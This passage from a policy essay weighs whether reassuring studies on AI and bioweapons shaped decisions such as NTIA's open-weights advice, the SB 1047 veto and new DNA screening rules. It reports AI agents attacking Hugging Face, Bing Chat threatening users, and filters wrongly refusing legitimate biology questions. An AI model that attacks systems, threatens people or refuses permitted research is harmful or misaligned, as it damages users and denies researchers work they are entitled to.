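The best example of officials relying on reassurance concerns open-weight models. In his order, Biden had asked for advice on whether to restrict them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, responded in July 2024 with its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*.

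In the weapons section of *Public Safety*, NTIA wrote that no current models, open or closed, "offer uplift on these tasks relative to open source information resources on the Internet". The footnote to that sentence gives no evidence for it, only a possible counterexample, the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Elsewhere in the section, NTIA cited RAND's study for a weaker claim, which RAND's data do support, that it "remains unclear" how the information people can get from open models compares with what they can find in closed models or search engines. NTIA also noted that making a pathogen takes expertise and equipment as well as information. It had therefore adopted two of the usual downplaying arguments, and it stated the one about uplift more strongly than the research allowed.

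It is less clear that this affected NTIA's advice to leave open weights unrestricted for now. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that NTIA weighed only the marginal risk of open weights, not the risks of AI in general. On that approach, a finding of no uplift counts against a restriction. But according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency's reason was that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", and it preferred to build up the evidence first. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described its position as monitoring open models but not mandating restrictions. By the standard of Casper and colleagues, that is a legitimate response to thin evidence, provided somebody does the monitoring.

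NTIA also found the added risk unclear for hacking, which RAND's experiment did not cover, and gave considerable weight to the benefits of open models for research, so it would probably have given the same advice without RAND's study. There is no earlier NTIA position to compare with, because the agency only asked for public comments in February 2024, a month after RAND published.

### The California veto

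Downplaying looks more likely to have changed policy in the case of California's SB 1047 bill. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against "critical harms", including biological weapons. Members of Congress who opposed it had complained that there was little scientific evidence, and Governor Newsom then asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed it. Those two remarks alone could make the veto look like a victory for people who downplay the risk.

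The full message gives a different impression, since part of the governor's stated case was that the bill would miss some of the danger. Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, doesn't mention biology or weapons of any kind. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that it would apply strict rules to trivial uses of a large system while ignoring smaller, specialised models that might be "equally or even more dangerous", and so could give the public a false sense of security. The War on the Rocks article raises the same concern about biological design tools.

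He also rejected the downplaying position, disagreeing with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and writing that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He mentioned empirical evidence just after that, as a condition for any future law California might pass on its own.

Newsom could have written all this and still have listened to people who think the risk is exaggerated. In a press release from the California State Senate, Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that Newsom faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he rejected any suggestion that it had no empirical basis. But a simpler explanation for the veto than doubts about biological risk is that Newsom wanted to keep AI companies in California. CNN (2024), carrying a Reuters report, noted the industry's objection that the bill could drive them out of the state, and Newsom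 says early in his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The veto did delay regulation. Newsom said he would work with researchers on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If the stricter bill was better, Californians lost something by the veto, but nothing in the governor's message connects that loss to an argument about biological weapons.

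### What happened after the calmer studies

RAND and OpenAI published their results in January 2024. If those results had made officials complacent, new safeguards should have become less common after that.

| Date | Decision | Effect on safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | US framework on synthetic DNA | Adds conditions for federally funded buyers |
| July 2024 | NTIA's advice on open-weight models | No restriction, monitoring instead |
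| September 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | Blocks rules for the largest models |
| October 2024 | US memorandum on AI and national security | Adds tests for help with biological weapons |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Biden's AI order | Removes reporting duties for developers |
| May 2025 | US order on biological research | Tells agencies to revise or replace the DNA framework |
| October 2026 | British AI Biosecurity Lab | Adds money for detection and medicines |
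| November 2026 | New US rules on synthetic DNA | Adds verification and penalties |

The October 2024 memorandum doesn't fit very well with the claim that downplaying the risk changed policy. It told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, including tests of how far they could speed up work on biological and chemical weapons. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) explains that the memorandum also gave agencies 210 days to plan classified tests. Officials probably would not have ordered this testing if they had thought that the January studies had settled the question.

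The sharpest change in policy came a year after the studies, on the first day of Trump's second term, when he rescinded Biden's AI order along with dozens of others. Three days later he issued an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The reassuring studies may have made it easier to drop the biological provisions in Biden's order with little objection, but the timing suggests that the election caused the change.

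The British government has become more worried. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces what appears to be the official text. One reason given there is that more capable AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity". OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and technical support. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the government is also adding £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

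However, the lab is a weak test of whether downplaying the risk can block action, because people who downplay it had little reason to object to the lab. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, which is much of what Wilke recommends. It will be an independent non-profit, and the announcement gives it no authority over which models companies release.

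The companies that warn about the risk also have much better access to government than a sceptical virologist who writes a blog. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford of Anthropic, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, welcoming the lab.

### A late rule on DNA orders

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the synthetic DNA policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check who their customers are, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules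 can lose their funding immediately and their eligibility for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The revised or replacement framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening was 15 months late. An order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the existing one, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The deadline passed that summer, and the following June the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House science office whether it was considering tighter rules.

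This is the clearest delay to a biosecurity safeguard in the record, and the available explanations for it don't involve downplaying. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that the administration largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity after it scrapped the old framework. Interest in AI risks, including biological ones, revived after the temporary ban on Anthropic's Fable and after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, though that attack had nothing to do with biology. Officials had not turned against screening in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, lists the administration's AI Action Plan among the documents that support screening. The list also includes the final report of the biotechnology commission that ITIF had quoted as a reassuring source.

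Warnings about AI don't fully explain the rule either. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the recent momentum to national security worries in both parties, support from industry and biosecurity incidents.

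Congress has moved even more slowly. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research. By mid-November neither it nor a related House bill had become law, though both have sponsors from both parties. Hopkins lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. Since bills with bipartisan support can stall for this long, a delay in another safeguard is weak evidence that arguments against it caused the delay.

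### Whether talk of physical obstacles redirects policy

People who say that materials and skill are the real obstacles have a good answer to the charge of complacency, because they are telling governments where to act. If a lack of knowledge isn't what stops an attacker, a government should worry less about chatbots and more about suppliers. For this reason, the War on the Rocks article recommends that governments focus on DNA orders. Synthetic DNA is the only item on the list of supplies that points to a particular kind of virus, whereas laboratories all over the world use the rest for ordinary medicine and industry.

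Reactions to the November policy support this argument, because two scientists who read the evidence on chatbots very differently wanted more or less the same rule. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report, quotes Drew Endy, who doubts that current chatbots change much, and Kevin Esvelt, who finds some of their answers alarming. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt also welcomed it, though he thought some of the policy's wording vague and regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers.

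Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the open letter of June 2026, which asked Congress for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The letter, printed in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and claims that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI as signatories, along with life scientists, security experts from both parties and leaders of American companies that make DNA. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* also names David Baker, who won a Nobel prize for designing proteins, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Hindustan Times adds Alexandr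 Wang of Meta and the investor Paul Graham.

That is an unusual group, but it doesn't quite show that people who downplay the risk agree. The signatories these accounts single out don't include Wilke, Bellamy or Belloux. The letter is also less neutral about AI than it claims. A firm sceptic might well refuse to sign its statements that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures and that "the trend is hard to dispute".

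Some of the agreement also comes from self-interest. ChinaTalk points out that screening costs DNA suppliers money but barely affects AI developers. Suppliers who already screen have their own motive, because they may lose orders to competitors who don't, as Gammack explains from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. None of this makes screening a bad idea, but it does mean that an AI executive can sign the letter without accepting any limit on his own products.

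The redirection argument is also incomplete unless the sceptic says what policy should follow. Someone who says that pathogens are hard to obtain might want to keep them hard to obtain, or might conclude that nothing more needs doing. Endy drew the first conclusion, and ITIF partly did so by approving of biosecurity rules in general. Mauroni treated the same obstacles as a reason to question the spending. A legislator who hears only that the obstacles are physical could draw either conclusion, so it is fair to ask anyone who makes this argument which control they want strengthened.

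### What DNA screening leaves undecided

A sceptic can call for DNA screening without saying what to do about AI models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders, and it also encouraged developers to release open-weight models. People who think materials are the bottleneck will find this consistent, while those who worry that a release can't be undone will think the government dealt with only the easier half of the problem.

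Safeguards on AI models stop more attackers when DNA screening is weaker. In an invented example, 100 attackers all need to order DNA, screening stops 80 percent of the orders it covers, and model safeguards would independently stop half of the attackers. If screening covers every order, 20 attackers get through without the safeguards and 10 with them, so the safeguards stop another 10. If screening covers half of the orders, 60 get through without the safeguards and 30 with them, so they stop another 30. If all the attackers can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, 100 get through without the safeguards and 50 with them, so they stop 50.

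The redirection argument is partly right, because good supply controls make restrictions on AI less valuable, but it assumes controls that don't exist yet. The American policy leaves out privately funded laboratories and companies, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NIST has to write the standards and test the suppliers if it can find the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, points out that the policy applies only in the United States and that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

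AI may also make screening harder. Gammack says that most current systems compare orders with known pathogens and toxins, which works less well as AI designs sequences less like those found in nature. Many of these design tools are small and specialised, and some, such as Evo 2, are open. A government that relies on screening therefore still has to decide how to handle the release of such tools.

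Practitioners seem to accept this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. They considered controls outside the models, such as DNA screening, the most practical place to act. They also thought safeguards on the models were necessary but not sufficient. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped organise and pay for the meeting, so few firm sceptics may have attended.

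### How much evidence of cause there is

There is very little evidence that downplaying has changed policy. An official NTIA text included an exaggerated version of a reassuring claim and didn't recommend restricting open-weight models, but this doesn't show that the claim changed the agency's advice. The documents point to other causes for the outcome of SB 1047 and the delay in the DNA policy.

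Officials heard the doubts, since the US State Department sponsored the article in which Lentzos and colleagues argued that headlines about AI and biological weapons were misleading and that the anticipated risk was still hypothetical. But the article warned against both apathy and exaggeration, and the memorandum ordering tests for biological threats came out six weeks later.

The most specific testimony comes from a participant in the Washington meeting, who said that the research shaping policymakers' understanding in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan attended, so some of those present were in a position to know what research policymakers relied on. The remark supports Moulange's worry about outdated advice better than anything in the official texts. But it is one person's remark,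 and Houlahan later co-sponsored a House bill on DNA screening, which a complacent legislator would be unlikely to do.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to get. Early drafts of the NTIA report might show whether anyone proposed restrictions and then withdrew them because of RAND's study. Researchers could also give some legislative staff a reassuring result with its date and limits, give others the same result without them, and ask both groups which safeguards they would support. If including the date and limits made no difference to the answers, the case against careless reassurance would be much weaker.

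## How practitioners and governments should weigh reassuring evidence

A government can decide on a safeguard without settling whether the danger is real or exaggerated. A safeguard is worth adopting if the expected harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, including its price and any research it slows down. To estimate that harm, officials multiply how much AI raises the yearly chance of an attack by the damage such an attack would do, and then by the share of attacks the safeguard would stop.

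Suppose AI adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would do a trillion dollars of damage, so the expected harm is 8 billion dollars a year. Officials are considering two safeguards, one costly and one cheap. Then a trial finds no clear benefit from AI, and the officials halve their estimate of the added risk to 0.4 points.

| | Costly safeguard | Cheap safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
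| Yearly cost | $3 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Share of the added attacks it would stop | 50% | 20% |
| Expected harm prevented, before the trial | $4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Expected harm prevented, after the trial | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Added risk at which it just pays for itself | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |

After the trial, the costly safeguard is no longer worth adopting, but the cheap one still prevents harm worth four times its cost. The same description of the trial is therefore a sound argument against the costly safeguard but not against the cheap one. Whether an argument that downplays risk does harm depends partly on which decision people use it for.

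Halving the estimate is plausible. Given the counts from Active Site's laboratory trial, someone who had thought no effect and a doubling equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at 28 percent instead of 50. That cuts the expected effect on beginners by a little under half, at least for mid-2025 models.

Officials should also judge the risk by their average estimate, not by the outcome they think most likely. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI adds nothing, a 30 percent chance that it adds 0.5 points and a 10 percent chance that it adds 5 points. The average is 0.65 points. If a trial rules out only the last possibility, the average falls to about 0.17 points, even though the most likely outcome is still that AI adds nothing. A trial too small to detect a doubling can therefore be very reassuring if it rules out something much worse.

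### From test results to expected deaths

The added risk is the hardest number to supply, because a test of what a model can do isn't an estimate of how many people will die. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Righetti (2025) tried to turn test results into such an estimate. He considered only attacks that start an epidemic, kill more than 10,000 people and are carried out by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

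His model multiplies six estimates: the number of people with a given level of education and enough money, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then considered future AI systems that pass two thresholds. A randomised trial would have to show that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work, and a panel of experts would have to judge attack plans written with AI satisfactory. If both happened and nobody added new safeguards, he estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He put the cost of the extra deaths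 at roughly 100 billion dollars a year. By the decision rule, a safeguard that prevented a tenth of them would be worth up to 10 billion dollars a year.

These figures are very uncertain. The 90 percent range for the 1 percent estimate runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates implied about 6,000 extra deaths a year, half of Righetti's figure. Some of their ranges for individual inputs didn't overlap. They had also read his reasoning before they answered, so the similarity between their medians and his is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

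Righetti's model is more useful for working out what a reassuring result should change. In his central figures, nearly nine-tenths of the added risk comes from people without a doctorate in laboratory biology, so a trial with beginners is relevant to most of that risk. A rough calculation from the Active Site results puts the true effect of AI between 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of his 10-point threshold, although the trial couldn't rule out a doubling from a low starting point.

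The trial's tasks only resembled the work Righetti had in mind, and participants had eight weeks instead of three months. The shorter time may matter less than it seems, because he estimated that only about a third of the attackers who put in a month of effort would persist for three. He based this estimate on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and checked it against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships.

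But nearly half of the added risk in the model depends on Righetti's assumption that, among people without the doctorate, the share who try would double once an attack became easier. No laboratory trial can test that assumption. He gave a low rating to the evidence on how many people would try, and al-Zawahiri's message suggests that public warnings can affect that number too. The model also leaves out larger groups and states, so a reassuring answer about lone wolves does not cover the trained scientists in Anthropic's September cases.

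### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Martin Casado, an investor whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to wait until they understand the marginal risk. Others would act whenever nobody can rule out a serious danger. A trial the size of Active Site's could neither demonstrate nor exclude a doubling of beginners' success, so a government that requires proof of danger would still do nothing, and one that requires proof of safety would still act.

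If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts that makes no policy recommendations. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described two kinds of early-warning scheme meant to ease the dilemma. One requires safeguards once there is new evidence of risk, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

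Biology makes the dilemma worse. A realistic weapons trial might break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers usually study harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Information about what states are doing is often classified. Experts at the Washington meeting organised with the Federation of American Scientists (2026) added that biological data are uncertain and vary from place to place, which makes it hard to establish what people could do before AI. Many still thought they could meaningfully reduce the risk now.

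A credible possibility of serious harm is enough to justify a safeguard that imposes little burden and that a company can switch off, but it is sensible to require proof of danger before adopting one that is burdensome and hard to remove. A developer should have to provide more evidence of safety before publishing a model permanently than before releasing one it can withdraw.

Chatbots currently have more safeguards than biological AI tools do. Leading companies put extra filters on their chatbots and can change those filters at any time. But Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Another study rated 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Many of these tools are also valuable in medicine, so restricting them could hinder medical work.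 Still, a study that finds no evidence that chatbots help beginners doesn't justify leaving biological tools unexamined.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's May 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example of a company acting on a danger it couldn't rule out. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that had crossed a capability threshold or that the company couldn't show was far enough below it. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but it applied them and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

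The protections were fairly narrow. Filters checked questions and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were meant to stop long sequences of such help rather than hide single facts that anyone could look up. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing the protections because it expected its next models to be more likely to need them.

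OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar decisions that year. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI took precautions with ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 even though it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning.

Anthropic's later decisions depended more on what kind of help a model could give. It now uses CB-1 for the ability to help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for a much greater ability to help with new ones. An unofficial summary of its evaluations, *Section 2*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 in 2026. By then, the company's revised policy relied less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and later gave Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological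 protections.

Anthropic judged that another model, Sonnet 5, gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up the work of experts. This reassurance is useful because readers can see which people it covers.

Anthropic's 2025 precaution looks reasonable in hindsight, since within about a year the company thought its models needed such protection. This doesn't show that Opus 4 needed it. The laboratory trial suggests that unfiltered models of that period gave beginners modest help at most, so the filters may have prevented little harm by beginners at first. But using them early gave Anthropic time to practise and a chance to find and fix the filters' mistakes. The trial organiser writing for METR points out that filters take months to develop, so a company that starts only after a worrying trial will be late.

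A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. In 2026 Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new wording requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may be one, but the new threshold sounds harder to reach. A statement that a model falls below CB-2 is less reassuring if readers can't tell whether the model would also have fallen below the old threshold.

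The group MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1, a later model, doesn't reach CB-2. It noted that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. It knew of no new automated CB-2 test since the one Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic could be right, but outsiders will find its conclusion hard to reproduce.

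### What safeguards cost researchers

Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 filters would sometimes affect legitimate questions. Even a small error rate can waste a lot of time, because nearly everyone who asks about biology is harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million biology questions in a week, ten of them from would-be attackers. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the dangerous questions and 0.5 percent of the others would stop nine dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. If each mistake loses a researcher ten minutes, the total is about 8,300 hours, or a week's work for about 200 people.

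These numbers are invented, but they show that a critic like Kristian Andersen might get the most relief from a lower error rate. If the company cut the rate from 0.5 to 0.05 percent without letting through more dangerous questions, the loss would fall to the working week of about 20 people, and nobody would have to agree about the risk first. The burden also falls more heavily on virologists than on most biologists, because virologists ask far more questions that resemble dangerous ones. A government would therefore need figures from each field, including how often researchers give up on a project or switch to another model.

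Companies can also give different users different access. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 with more limited access. This could spare a vetted virologist many refusals. But vetting takes time, and a large university can manage the paperwork more easily than a small laboratory or a scientist in a country that the company doesn't serve. The September cases show that people will buy access through resellers. A company should account for these burdens and gaps before claiming that tiered access has solved the problem.

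### What a warning or a rebuttal should state

Kapoor and colleagues asked people who call open models dangerous to describe the threat and the existing level of risk. People who offer reassurance should meet the same standard. Both should say which model was tested and when, who used it, which stage of the work it helped with, and what the comparison was. They should also say how uncertain they are and what result would change their minds. Two well-known findings, one usually cited as reassurance and the other as a warning, look much less contradictory when described in this detail.

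| What to state | Active Site's laboratory trial | The score of OpenAI's o3 on virology questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and date | Leading chatbots of mid-2025, without safety filters | o3, early 2025 |
| User | Beginners | None, since the model answered alone |
| Stage | Practical laboratory tasks | Written troubleshooting questions |
| Comparison | Beginners with only the internet | Virologists, 94 percent of whom it outperformed |
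| Main uncertainty | The trial could easily have missed a doubling of success | The score doesn't show how much a person in a laboratory would gain |
| What should change the conclusion | A clear gain in a trial with newer models | Repeated trials in which people gain nothing from models with high scores |

A critic could say that in 2025 beginners with chatbots completed a set of laboratory tasks about as often as beginners without them, that a moderate benefit remains possible, and that the result doesn't cover trained scientists or newer models. This is slightly longer than "chatbots don't help people make biological weapons", but it will still be true when the next model comes out.

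People leave out the last row most often, but respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did say how a particular trial result would change their estimate of the risk. A government could do the same for its policies by announcing beforehand which result would lead it to tighten or remove a given safeguard. If no plausible result would change the decision, officials shouldn't claim to be waiting for evidence.

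### When an interest matters

Nearly everyone in this debate gains something from being believed. An AI laboratory may attract investors by seeming powerful and customers by seeming safe. A developer of open-weight models has reason to make them look harmless. Funders want their programmes to look necessary, and academics want grants and freedom to experiment. Both sides have such interests, so pointing one out doesn't show which side is right.

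Readers should still know about business and funding ties. Casper and colleagues found that some of Bommasani's co-authors had unlisted ties to companies that new rules might affect, including a senior post at Meta and founding roles at companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. The same standard applies to ties to Open Philanthropy. Righetti discloses that he used to work there, and according to 1a3orn, it gave GovAI at least 5 million dollars.

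But if readers can check an argument themselves, an author's conflict of interest is only a reason to check it. Righetti published his inputs and an online calculator, so a sceptic who distrusts his estimate of how many people would attempt an attack can enter a lower one and see how the result changes. After that, Righetti's old job is little further reason for doubt. Likewise, an undisclosed tie to Meta doesn't make an argument about evidence invalid.

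A speaker's stake in a conclusion is a reason to discount the claim when readers have to take the speaker's word for it, particularly if the speaker also chooses which results to release. Suppose a developer would call its model safe 95 percent of the time if it is safe, and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. A reader who started at 50 percent confidence that the model is safe should rise only to 54 percent after hearing the developer's claim. If an independent tester would call the model safe 90 percent of the time if it is safe and 20 percent of the time if it isn't, the same claim from the tester should raise that reader's confidence to 82 percent. The developer's stake weakens its claim but doesn't make it more likely that the model is unsafe.

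Organizations can disclose selectively by staying silent as well as by giving false reassurance. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. Selective disclosure is a reason to give a source's evidence less weight, and that would apply equally to a biosecurity funder who published only worrying results.

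Admissions that go against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. An open-weight developer that reports its model helps with dangerous work is probably sincere, as is a virologist who supports limits on virology. Warnings from a company like Anthropic are harder to classify, because they might hurt the company by frightening regulators but help it by impressing investors. Outside testing is the only good way to check such warnings.

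### Ways to get better evidence

Trials with plans published in advance are the most useful method available, because researchers can't choose the main measure after seeing the results. Active Site had to look for other analyses because so few participants finished the core tasks. The next trial should therefore name partial progress as the main measure in its plan and recruit enough people to detect a difference that matters to the decision.

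Such trials are cheap compared with the policies they inform. In the example at the start of this section, wrongly keeping the costly safeguard would waste a billion dollars a year. A trial that cost 1.9 million dollars, as Active Site's did, would pay for itself if it had a 0.2 percent chance of preventing one year of that waste. METR's writer suggests that AI companies could pool the money or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Pooled funding would be better if the companies had no say over what the researchers published.

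Opponents could also design a trial together. They would agree on the tasks and the comparison group, and write down what each result would mean, so the losing side couldn't easily blame the design afterwards. Righetti's review was a modest step in this direction, because he sought specialists with different views, including Kathleen Vogel, whose book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* is about biological weapons. The reviewers still disagreed, but readers can now see which inputs they disagree about. A joint trial could easily end the same way, and would take longer to organise than an ordinary one.

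Dated forecasts make it easier to hold people to what they said, but forecasts of attacks are a poor way to find out who is right about AI and biology. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. It would take about 81 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the first estimate by even two to one. Forecasts of trial results are much more useful because they can be checked within months, as when Active Site's trial showed that virologists had overestimated its beginners.

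Sensitive evidence needs a different kind of review. Righetti's most dangerous scenario depends on whether AI could help experts identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and he suggests that a panel appointed by the American national security community should judge this in a secure setting. The panel could publish its verdict and the reasons it can safely give. This would allow more scrutiny than MCNAIR's review of public documents. But people with security clearances may share assumptions, so the panel should include scientists who doubt the danger and let them publish a dissent.

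People can correct their own side without a panel or budget. If somebody cites Active Site's trial as proof that chatbots are useless to attackers, a fellow sceptic can object more persuasively than someone who has spent years warning about the danger. Likewise, a biosecurity specialist is more persuasive than a sceptic when objecting to a campaigner's claim that o3's score proves beginners can now do a virologist's work. The correction also has to reach the people who heard the original claim. But a_g's concession about the Llama 2 study appeared in the comments under a blog post, where few legislators would have seen it.
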